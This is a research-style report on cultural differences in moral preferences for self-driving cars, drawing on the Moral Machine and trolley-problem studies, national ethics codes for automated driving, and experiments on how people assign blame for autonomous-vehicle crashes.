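The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also favour women and fit people more strongly than the others do, and favour humans over pets less strongly. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, a strong preference for saving more lives is most typical of the Western cluster. All three clusters favour pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers, to about the same extent.

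Translation doesn't explain the clusters, because they also appeared among people who looked only at the pictures and never opened the written description. But a country's cluster is a poor substitute for data on the country itself. France, for example, is in the same cluster as Colombia and a different one from Germany, so a developer who relied on clusters would treat France like Colombia.

### A weaker preference is not the opposite preference

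Standardised scores make countries look further apart than they are. Suppose the effect of being young is 0.41 in one country and 0.57 in another, and the average of all countries is 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The z-scores are −1 and +1, which put the countries on opposite sides of a chart centred on the average. Yet people in both countries clearly favour the young, sparing them in 70.5% of choices in the first and 78.5% in the second, a difference of eight percentage points.

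Standardising also gives every attribute the same influence on the clusters. If the effect of being a pedestrian is 0.08 in the first country and 0.12 in the second, the average is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the z-scores are again −1 and +1. The gap between 54% and 56% then separates the countries as much as the gap between 70.5% and 78.5%.

The Moral Machine's public website uses another scale that is just as easy to misread. It gives the country with the weakest preference a score of 0 and the one with the strongest a score of 1. Japan scores 0 for sparing more lives, but this doesn't mean people there are indifferent. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, went back to the original data and found that Japan's effect is 0.374, which means people there spared the larger group in about 69% of choices. In all 130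 countries, people favoured the larger group, the young and those of higher status.

The age scores can be converted back too. The strongest effect in the website's ranking is 0.585, and Ng and Kasneci's checks imply that the weakest is about 0.32.

| | Website's score for sparing the young | Choices that spare the young (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | 0.68 | 75% |
| United States | 0.63 | 74% |
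| Japan | 0.28 | 70% |
| China | 0.10 | 67% |

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* wrongly cites the Moral Machine as showing that Asian cultures value older people's lives more. A company that believed this might program its cars in China to protect the old at the expense of children, although about two-thirds of the Chinese choices spared the young over the old.

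Ng and Kasneci applied the Moral Machine scores, which measure whom people would spare, to robots that must choose whom to help first. A robot might have to choose, for example, between comforting a child and comforting a grandparent. They put such cases to four AI language models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and compared the answers with the scores for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The models matched national differences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. But the researchers didn't put the robot scenarios to people in those countries. Someone who would save a child from a car might still think the robot should attend to the grandmother first, so the comparison depends on an untested assumption, as Ng and Kasneci partly acknowledge.

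### What the differences go with

Awad and colleagues compared each country's preferences with other facts about that country. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists put the countries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Characteristic of the country | Preference that increases with it | Correlation | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
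| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| GDP per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |

Countries culturally more distant from the United States tend to have moral preferences less like American ones (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries).

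Each correlation has a plausible explanation. Collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people, which could weaken the preference for sparing the young. People in countries with weak institutions see rules broken without punishment, so they may be more forgiving of jaywalkers. People who regularly encounter inequality may come to treat the rich and the poor unequally themselves. Alternatively, egalitarian norms may reduce both inequality and status bias.

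Awad and colleagues say they don't attempt to establish the causes, though they did check that the relationships hold when they control for several other characteristics of the countries. A rank correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the rankings, and one of 0.3 for less than a tenth. Neighbouring countries also share languages, religions and history, so the many Latin American countries in the data, for example, are not all independent tests of whether inequality affects moral judgement.

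These correlations would be a poor basis for setting a machine's parameters for a particular country. A developer who wanted to know how Peruvians feel about jaywalkers would learn more from a small survey in Peru than from the country's GDP.

### Who played

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, often because they had seen it on social media or in the news. Among the roughly 586,000 who gave details about themselves, 27% were women. Most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

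To defend the data, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers so that the sample matched a large official survey on sex, age, income and education. The nine preferences kept the same direction and order, except for the very weak one between passengers and pedestrians. They also found that personal characteristics made little difference. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular respondents all favoured the same side on every attribute. The shortage of women is therefore less serious than it looks. Even if men and women differed by 0.1 in their preference for the young, changing the sample from 71% men to 50% would change the result by only about 0.02.

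They also see it as a good sign that the clusters resemble established cultural maps and that economic data predict the answers. People clicking at random wouldn't produce such patterns, but a bias in who took part could, if that bias varied with a country's wealth, as it does in online panels. Some of the correlation with GDP might then reflect who in a country was online rather than what its population thinks. Reweighting the American sample can't settle this, and weighting by age and sex wouldn't correct for participants' interest in moral puzzles or self-driving cars.

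The small national samples are a more basic problem. If 101 people make 17 decisions each, only about 260 decisions focus on age, and the estimated effect has a margin of error of at least plus or minus 0.1. Countries' estimates range from about 0.32 to 0.585, so chance alone could move a country far up or down the ranking. Small samples are also the most likely to produce extreme results. Ng and Kasneci found that the two strongest preferences for the young in the full data came from Guernsey and Réunion, both small territories that the public ranking apparently leaves out.

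Agrawal and colleagues found a dilemma in which the car could kill either four people or a dog and three cats, and in the data more than 99% of 649 participants killed the people. The researchers treat this as noise, but it can hardly be chance, and a prank or a recording fault seems more likely. One such case makes no difference among 39.6 million decisions, but it could greatly change the results for a country with a hundred respondents.

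Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers "should not embrace our data as the final word". They suggest that their sample probably resembles the first users of autonomous vehicles. Even if it does, pedestrians of all kinds will encounter the cars, including many who would never visit such a website.

### When people may treat everyone alike

The Moral Machine made visitors choose whose lives to spare and gave them no way to answer that age shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this forced choice created the apparent preference for some people's lives over others'. They tested this claim in three studies.

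In the first study, 2,352 people, in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, answered eight separate questions about how to program the cars. About half had to choose between two groups, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

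The wording may have made the third option more popular, because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. In their second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed it to deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obey the law rather than lawbreakers. In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on factors such as the number of people and whether it would have to swerve, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car.

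Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, object that the equal option sounds attractive only because of its wording. One could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that even the moderate rewording in the second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

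They also argue that Moral Machine visitors who wanted an age-blind car could have ignored age in their own choices, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. But it would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age, or if visitors who preferred to spare the old had balanced those who preferred to spare the young. Even if half of the visitors had ignored age, the effect could still have been 0.49.

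The reply's new data are more persuasive. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to explain their decisions saw a slider for each attribute. They could move the age slider towards a baby or an elderly person, or leave it in the middle to treat both equally. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, most answers favoured humans, more lives, the young and people who cross legally. Equality was the most common answer for fitness, sex, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course against swerving, all of which had produced weak preferences in the dilemmas. The slider answers clearly differed from the dilemma choices only on social status, where people had tended to spare those of higher status in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

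The sliders have a weakness, because each one started at a position estimated from that person's earlier choices. Anyone who had spared children found the age slider already set towards the baby. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at people who had moved the slider in question, but the starting position could still have influenced how far they moved it. The gap for status is more credible because people had to move the slider away from its starting position to produce it. That gap also changes the meaning of the correlation with inequality, since people in unequal countries may be showing a bias they wouldn't want a car to copy.

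A later experiment helps narrow the disagreement. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat them equally" doesn't tell a car what to do. They replaced it with three rules that a car could follow without looking at personal features: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between killing one kind of person and the other. Each of 102 participants considered all of them in dilemmas about age, gender and status.

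| Share who wanted the car to ignore the attribute (%) | Gender | Status | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bigman and Gray, "treat equally" | 97.9 | – | 77.3 |
| Bigman and Gray, save and kill without considering it | 92.6 | 84.7 | 61.1 |
| Paulo and colleagues, a specific rule | 89.5 | 73.5 | 41.2 |

Support for ignoring gender hardly changes with the wording, but support for ignoring age falls by almost half. In the last experiment, 58.8% of answers favoured saving the child, which went against the earlier argument by Bigman, one of the researchers, that people want equal treatment. A sample of 102 is small, and the three experiments differ in more than wording. Still, people seem much less sure that they want an age-blind car when they have to consider what it would do.

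Staying on course was the most popular impartial rule, with 76% choosing it when it was available, compared with 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating. In the Moral Machine, the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine. Both results can hold because people may care little whether the car swerves when lives or ages are at stake, but still prefer it to stay on course when they want to ignore everything else. Paulo and colleagues note that no single rule suits every crash. If a car is heading for a mother and child and could save either one by swerving, staying on course kills both.

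Bigman and Gray questioned only Americans and Britons, so their studies didn't test whether countries differ. The Moral Machine did compare countries, but different views can produce the same result in it. Suppose the effect of being young is 0.35 in one country. Perhaps 35% of people there always spare the young and the rest ignore age, or perhaps 67.5% always spare the young and 32.5% always spare the old. Most people would accept a car that treats everyone alike in the first case, but almost nobody would in the second. The weaker preference for the young in Eastern countries might therefore mean that more people there want equal treatment, but nobody can tell from forced choices.

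*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in which British respondents generally supported saving the most lives, while Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians. The paper describes this as consistent with the difference between the Western and Eastern clusters. However, Awad and colleagues found that all three clusters favoured pedestrians to about the same extent, so the result probably applies to Japan rather than to the East in general. The paper gives communitarian values as a possible cause, along with lower car ownership and recent news about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians. If the news is responsible, the preference could fade as coverage declines.

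### Sacrificing one person to save five

Philosophers' trolley problems provide another comparison. They involve a human bystander rather than an autonomous vehicle, but they test a choice that a car might also face, which is whether to kill one person in order to save several. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put three versions to 70,000 people on the Moral Machine website, with at least 200 people in each country:

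- Switch: a runaway railway wagon will kill five workers unless a man diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one.
- Loop: the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the wagon saves them only because it hits the one person and stops.
- Footbridge: the man can stop the wagon only by pushing a large person off a bridge in front of it.

On average across the 42 countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. This suggests that people everywhere find it worse to use someone's death to save others, and worse still to push the person by hand. Awad and colleagues think that such a universal pattern reflects basic mental processes rather than cultural norms, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this.

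Americans were much more willing to accept the sacrifice than people in China or Japan, which fits the Moral Machine's finding that the preference for saving more lives was weaker in China and Japan. This is not independent confirmation, though, because both sets of data come from volunteers on the same website. Of the trolley study's participants who gave demographic information, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues observe that comparing the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the contrast between West and East. Americans are among the most willing in the West, while the Chinese and Japanese are among the least willing in Asia, where countries differ widely.

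The researchers link these differences to relational mobility, meaning how easily people can form new relationships. Earlier experiments found that people have less trust in someone who would sacrifice one person to save five. In a society where lost friends are hard to replace, people would risk more by expressing such a view, and might even stop holding it. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with willingness to make the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. Asian countries accounted for most of the relationship, and only about six of them had data. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

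Bago, Kovacs and Protzko later tested trolley problems even more widely in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, grouping countries into the same Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people in all 45 countries were more willing to pull the switch than to push someone off the bridge. Bago and colleagues found that people in every cluster were less willing to sacrifice someone when it required physical force. It was less clear in the Eastern and Southern clusters whether force mattered more when the death was also intended, because the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

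They also found no strong association between individualism and the answers, which counts against a general rule that individualist societies care more about how many lives are saved. The finding is compatible with the Moral Machine's correlation of 0.50 between individualism and sparing more lives, because in the Moral Machine staying on course could save either group, while in a trolley problem saving the five always requires someone to act.

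Almost all of this evidence comes from people who answer questions on a screen. *Beyond Trolleyology* calls direct studies of cultural differences scarce, but mentions one in which Indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to judge by the greater good.

In 2020, Awad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to study moral preferences with nationally representative samples in 42 countries. A developer or regulator could learn a good deal from a much smaller project. With 1,000 representative respondents in each of a few countries, such as Japan, Indonesia and Mexico, a survey could detect differences between countries of about five percentage points in the share of people who want a car to ignore age. It would need to let every respondent choose between saving the child, saving the old person and having the car stay on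 course regardless of who is in front of it.

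## Turning moral preferences into rules

Suppose that in 70% of their choices, respondents to a national survey had a self-driving car spare a child and hit an old man. An engineer in that country could write this preference into the car's behavioural specification, refuse on principle, or ignore it because such crashes are rare. Each option has able defenders. Official and expert bodies have also written ethics codes, which don't always match the public's choices.

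### What a majority may decide

The best argument for listening to the public is that people have to live with the cars. A rule that most of them find outrageous could turn them against a technology that saves lives. Officials can listen without holding a referendum, by finding out what people want, giving it weight when experts disagree, and explaining themselves when they decide otherwise. Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, go further. They want the Chinese government to impose one ethical standard on the whole industry, and they think broad public discussion can settle what it contains.

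In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the philosopher John Harris argues that agreement among citizens doesn't give anyone a moral licence to program cars to kill particular people. This objection is strong for age and status, because an old man's claim not to be run over doesn't weaken when he is outvoted. The Moral Machine also gives Harris some support, because a designer who copied visitors' choices about status would have built in a bias that most of them rejected in their slider answers.

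But somebody has to decide, and Harris's objection applies to experts too. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission with fourteen members. Its report, BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the automobile club ADAC and a bishop among them, but nobody from a cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation. The members heard outside specialists and had far longer to think than someone clicking through 13 dilemmas, which is a good reason to take their arguments seriously. But it gives them no more authority over the old man's life than the public has.

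A reasonable compromise is to base rules on public preferences, within limits set by basic rights. Surveys could then influence how long a car should wait behind a cyclist, but not whether women count for more than men.

Even within those limits, surveys like the Moral Machine don't measure how much more people value one life than another, which an engineer needs to know. Suppose a car can either stay on course, with a 40% chance of killing a child who may jump clear, or swerve and certainly kill an old man. Swerving makes sense only if the rule gives the child's life more than 2.5 times the weight of the man's (1 / 0.4). The 70% in the survey were choosing between two certain deaths, so their answers don't show whether they would accept that multiple or any other.

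### Approving of a car and buying it

People can also want one thing as citizens and another as customers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. The participants were all US residents recruited through a website that pays people for small tasks, so they may not represent even the American public.

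In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on the number saved. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval in the second survey was 23%.

The third survey asked 259 people to imagine being in the car with another person, such as a family member. They still leaned towards calling it moral for the car to sacrifice its passengers, but few wanted to buy such a car. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In the fourth survey, people supported others having the self-sacrificing car as strongly as they rated it moral, but were again less inclined to buy it themselves. This is a social dilemma, because each buyer does best by owning the protective car while everyone else owns the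 self-sacrificing one.

A law could take away the choice, but it might also keep people from buying autonomous vehicles at all. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the law required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warn that by delaying adoption, the law could cause more deaths than it prevents. If autonomous vehicles prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the sacrifice rule prevented another 5, a one-year delay would cancel out 200 years of the rule's benefit.

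These answers are about buying a car that was not on sale in 2015. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car or choose its settings, and they may care less about a ten-minute ride than about the family car. The gap may also be a different size in other countries. The strong Japanese preference for protecting pedestrians, for example, doesn't show whether people there would get into a car that put pedestrians first.

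### Whether such crashes are worth designing for

In *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, Li Dashan argues that the whole debate is mistaken because a self-driving car should be an expert driver. For that it needs what he calls first-order rules, such as traffic law, which make it safe, efficient and comfortable. He thinks higher-order principles such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, are neither necessary nor feasible and would make the car a worse driver.

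The practical case for this view is good. To choose a victim, a car would have to recognise everyone in its path, know that it couldn't stop, and predict who would die on each course. The German commission acknowledged in 2017 that cars could not yet reliably assess the consequences of a crash. The rarity of such choices also matters. If a country has 3,000 road deaths a year and one in a thousand involves a real choice of victim, even a perfect rule would change who dies in only three cases. Better brakes or sensors that prevented 1% of the deaths would save 30 people.

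Luo and Mei reply that obeying traffic law and pleasing users aren't moral algorithms, and that society won't trust cars that lack them. A simpler reply is that every car does something when it can't stop. Even braking hard in its own lane is a rule that a million cars with the same software will follow. One crash in which a car couldn't stop could get more attention than a year of ordinary ones, so the maker should be able to explain the rule beforehand. This is a reason to publish a simple rule, but not to rank possible victims.

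### Thirty centimetres from a cyclist

Cars also distribute danger when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. Moving 30 cm away from the cyclist makes the cyclist safer but puts the car's passenger in more danger, because the car passes closer to the lorry. The lorry driver is safe in the cab either way. The figures below are invented.

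| Per billion passes | Original position | 30 cm further from the cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions with the cyclist | 20 | 12 |
| Cyclists killed (30% of these collisions) | 6 | 3.6 |
| Collisions with the lorry | 5 | 20 |
| Passengers killed (20% of these collisions) | 1 | 4 |
| Total deaths | 7 | 7.6 |

Passing a cyclist almost never hurts anyone, but 100,000 cars that each pass 27 cyclists a day make about a billion passes a year. Moving over would save 2.4 cyclists a year and kill three more passengers, without any car ever selecting who dies.

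A rule could weigh these risks in several ways:

- Minimise total deaths: the car stays where it is, because 7 is less than 7.6.
- Protect whoever is in most danger: the car moves, which reduces the highest individual risk from 6 to 4.
- Make the risks as equal as possible: the car moves, which reduces the gap between the two people from 5 to 0.4.
- Put the passenger first: the car stays.
- Give extra weight to the cyclist, who brings less danger to the road: the car moves if the weight is large enough.

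If the rule counts a cyclist's death as w times a passenger's, the car should move when

6w + 1 > 3.6w + 4

which means when w is greater than 1.25. This weight could be a local parameter. A car would stay put in a country that set it at 1.2 and move over in one that set it at 1.5. On many roads the difference wouldn't matter. If moving over led to 10 collisions with lorries instead of 20, total deaths would fall to 5.6, and every rule on the list except putting the passenger first would have the car move.

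The car can often slow down and pass the cyclist after the lorry has gone, which makes both people safer and delays the passenger by a few seconds. How a rule values time may therefore affect cyclists more often than how it weighs them against passengers.

Software can already take such risks into account. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained and tested a driving system on recorded traffic that included cyclists and pedestrians. They report that it reduced what they call ethical risk more than the comparison methods did, while still driving well. Engineers still have to decide how much each person's risk should count.

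Risk sharing therefore doesn't remove the moral question, and even age can still matter. Suppose an elderly cyclist would die in 60% of collisions instead of 30%. Moving over then reduces total deaths from 13 to 11.2, so a rule that simply minimises deaths gives an old cyclist more room than a young one. Participants in the Moral Machine had the opposite preference, for sparing the young, but they were asked only about deaths that were certain, so their answers can't show how people would want a car to divide small risks.

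### Official codes, clause by clause

One of the twenty rules in the German commission's report requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, which matches the strongest preference in the Moral Machine. The commission saw that the rule could have bad results, for example if the damaged property is a tanker that spills its oil. It still preferred a simple rule that existing technology could follow.

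In unavoidable crashes, the commission prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, one of its members, put it this way in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*: "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies." According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017), the government adopted a plan to implement the rules in August 2017. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has banned weighing lives by personal features.

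The German rule against considering age conflicts with the results of the Moral Machine experiment, in which people favoured the young in every country compared. It may conflict less with what Germans would accept as policy, because the experiment made people choose whom to save and didn't measure how many Germans would object to a car that ignores age.

The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of people harmed should matter. It forbids setting one person's life against another's, yet says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It defends such programming by comparing it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. The comparison holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, as the commission requires.

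The cyclist example fails that condition. Moving over benefits only people who are the cyclist in more than about 56% of the passes they take part in, so someone who never cycles is worse off. A rule to spare the larger group has a similar flaw, because people who usually walk alone will more often be in the smaller one. The commission couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them. Moral Machine visitors in Western countries, by contrast, strongly preferred saving more lives.

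In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by independent experts for the European Commission, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues focus on how cars distribute risk among road users. They recommend that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is necessary to give them the same protection as other road users. They also argue that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash should follow from the way it distributes risk all the time, rather than from a separate list of whom to save. In the cyclist example, this favours moving over. It also fits the public's weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers. Britain's draft safety principles similarly rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

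China's science ministry released guidelines for research on driving automation on 23 July 2025. *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li Menghan, 2025) reports that they give priority to human life inside and outside the car, and that developers should seek ways to minimise harm in unavoidable crashes. *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) lists fairness among the basic principles. In *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025), Gong Ke, a member of the ethics subcommittee through which the ministry issued the guidelines, says they also address algorithmic discrimination. Neither newspaper report explains whether this would stop a car from favouring a child over an old person, as about two-thirds of Chinese choices in the Moral Machine did.

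Visitors from China showed a weaker preference than visitors from Western countries for saving more lives. But if "minimise harm" means saving as many people as possible, the Chinese guidelines appear to give more weight to the number of casualties than the German ones do. "Minimise harm" could also mean only braking as hard as possible.

China now also has guidelines for other robots, which a national ethics subcommittee issued on 30 November for researchers to consult (谷, 2026, *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*). People must be able to intervene and keep final control, and robots may not harm human life. Li Tao of Nankai University explains that human safety comes first when it conflicts with efficiency (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). For example, a delivery robot on a crowded pavement would have to put pedestrians' safety first, even if that made it late.

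In *自動運転に関する倫理指針・国際ガイドライン規格と刑法上の注意義務*, Hikasa (2023) counted only two Japanese guidelines on automated driving, and noted that the one on vehicle safety didn't cover how programmers should handle crash dilemmas. He also quoted the Science Council of Japan's 2023 call for ethics guidelines that respect Japanese culture and regional differences while comparing well internationally.

The research society IATSS has since written its own *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, which describe a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car. The car can brake but still hit him, swerve into a wall and endanger its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and endanger someone standing there. IATSS puts the occupant and the bystander first, because the pedestrian took the risk. This fits the worldwide preference for people who cross legally. It fits Japanese respondents'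 preference for pedestrians less clearly, because they may have been picturing pedestrians who had done nothing wrong. The argument that the pedestrian took the risk is also weaker if the pedestrian is a five-year-old.

These texts differ most on the position of passengers. The German commission wouldn't oblige car users to give up their lives for others, but it also ruled that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. These two principles seem to conflict in its example of a car on a hillside road that can go over a cliff or into a group of children. The Chinese legal scholar 蔡 (2022) argues in *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析*, a paper on criminal law, that the car may not kill innocent road users to save its passengers, who can be expected to bear the danger, but that it may kill the person who caused the emergency. Three-quarters of the Americans in the first passenger-sacrifice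 survey would probably agree with him about the passengers if there were ten children on the road.

### Whether codes differ less than publics

At first sight, countries' codes seem more alike than their survey results. The German and Chinese codes both put human life first, and the German, European and British texts all emphasise how risk falls on particular groups of road users. Committees also look at what others have done. IATSS writes in *レベル４自動運転車の安全な普及のためのガイドライン* (2026) that it took international trends into account, and ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023) offers ethical guidance for autonomous vehicles in every country.

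But people in every country also favour the young and the larger group, and countries differ only in how strong these preferences are. Codes rarely specify how strong a priority should be, so two of them can share a phrase such as "minimise harm" and still produce cars that behave differently. A fairer comparison would give the German, Chinese and Japanese committees the same cases, including the cyclist and the cliff, and ask each what the car should do.

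## Anticipating who will be blamed for a crash

Whatever ethics code a robotaxi follows, it will sometimes hit someone, and people will ask whose fault it was. The company would like to predict their answer, because blame affects whether passengers come back, how much jurors award and whether the city lets the service continue. Psychologists have run many experiments on blame for such crashes, but they have rarely asked people in two countries about the same crash.

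### How researchers measure blame

In a typical experiment, people read a short description of a crash and rate everyone involved. The researchers change one detail, such as whether a person or a machine was driving, and randomly assign each person one version. Any difference in the average ratings must then come from that detail or from chance. Most researchers ask how blameworthy each party is and how much each caused the harm, and some also ask what penalty or compensation would be right. People can answer these questions differently for the same party. For example, few people would want to punish a driver who hit a child running out from behind a van, even though she caused the injury.

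Legal liability, unlike blame, is a duty to pay or the possibility of prosecution. An insurer may have to pay for a crash even if nobody thinks it did anything wrong, and a passenger who owes nothing may still get angry messages.

### When a person and a machine share the driving

Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) ran the five best-known experiments, all with Americans. Each used scenarios in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct mistakes. Either a person drove with a machine as backup, or a machine drove with a person as backup, as with Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot.

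When the main driver was doing fine and the backup wrongly steered into the pedestrian, people blamed the backup heavily, and about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, both had made a mistake, and people blamed the person more. An earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the averages from the second experiment, which combine ratings of blame and cause on a scale from 0 to 100:

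| Who failed to avoid the pedestrian | Blame for the person | Blame for the car or its maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 76 | 36 |
| Person, with a machine as backup | 73 | 49 |
| Machine, with a person as backup | 70 | 60 |
| Machine alone | 33 | 76 |

A person who fails to correct the machine gets nearly as much blame as one who was driving alone. The machine gets much less blame for the same mistake when a person shares the driving than when it drives alone.

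This effect was far smaller among ordinary Americans than in the early experiments. In the first two experiments, whose participants came from a website that pays for small tasks, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The gap was 11 points in the fourth experiment, which presented the crash as a newspaper article, and 2.6 points when Awad and Levine repeated that experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. They emphasise that most demographic groups still blamed the human more. They also warn that juries may let carmakers off too lightly, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that warning.

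Jurors can blame the driver more than the company and still punish the company. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned the driver about two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash, but ordered Tesla to pay $242.5 million (as reported by The Asia Business Daily), most of it in punitive damages.

Later experiments also found that people judge the human harshly when a human and a machine work together. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that responsibility shifts towards a person who works with an AI, whether participants imagine themselves or someone else in that role. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame these drivers for crashes they can't reasonably avoid. Participants in that study who wrote that the vehicle is only a machine tended to hold both the driver and the manufacturer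 less responsible.

When a machine makes a mistake on its own, people often judge it more harshly than they would a human driver. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes experiments led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University in China. Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than a human driver who caused an equivalent crash. They also thought the victim should get more compensation, and judged the crash more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado gave 198 people six stories each. These participants also blamed machine drivers more, in both simple and complex situations.

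A robotaxi company can therefore expect more blame than a taxi firm would get for the same mistake, unless a safety driver is on board to take much of it. That is convenient for the company but unfair to a driver who had no realistic chance of reacting in time.

### The same crash in two countries

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people in total, including participants from China and South Korea. The stories involved the owner of a private driverless car, a robotaxi passenger or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them could control the vehicle, which injured a pedestrian in the same way each time. In both countries, participants held the users of driverless cars more responsible than the taxi passenger. They expected these users to foresee what might happen, but didn't think the users had more control.

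The comparison with an ordinary taxi matters because people may assign some blame to everyone involved. In the American experiment, participants gave 33 points of blame to the person inside a fully automated car and 36 to the maker of an ordinary car driven by a human. That habit can't explain why people blame a robotaxi passenger more than a taxi passenger. However, the robotaxi experiments compared only two East Asian countries, so Germans or Americans might judge the passenger differently.

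Pheby (2022), in *US/GB*, reports a poll in which 46% of Americans and 37% of Britons would hold the person in control responsible for a crash in autonomous mode. The company would be held responsible by 40% of Americans and a slightly smaller share of Britons, while 12% of Americans and 23% of Britons didn't know. Among people who chose either the person or the company, roughly half in each country chose the person, so the poll mainly shows that more Britons were undecided.

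The direct comparisons of blame for machines don't involve cars. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared 712 Japanese students with 422 American online workers. Participants read about a repairman or a repair robot in a mine who could save four people from a runaway train, but only by dropping a fifth person to his death. On average, they gave the robot 24 points of blame out of 100 for doing nothing, and the man 14. Both got about 42 for acting.

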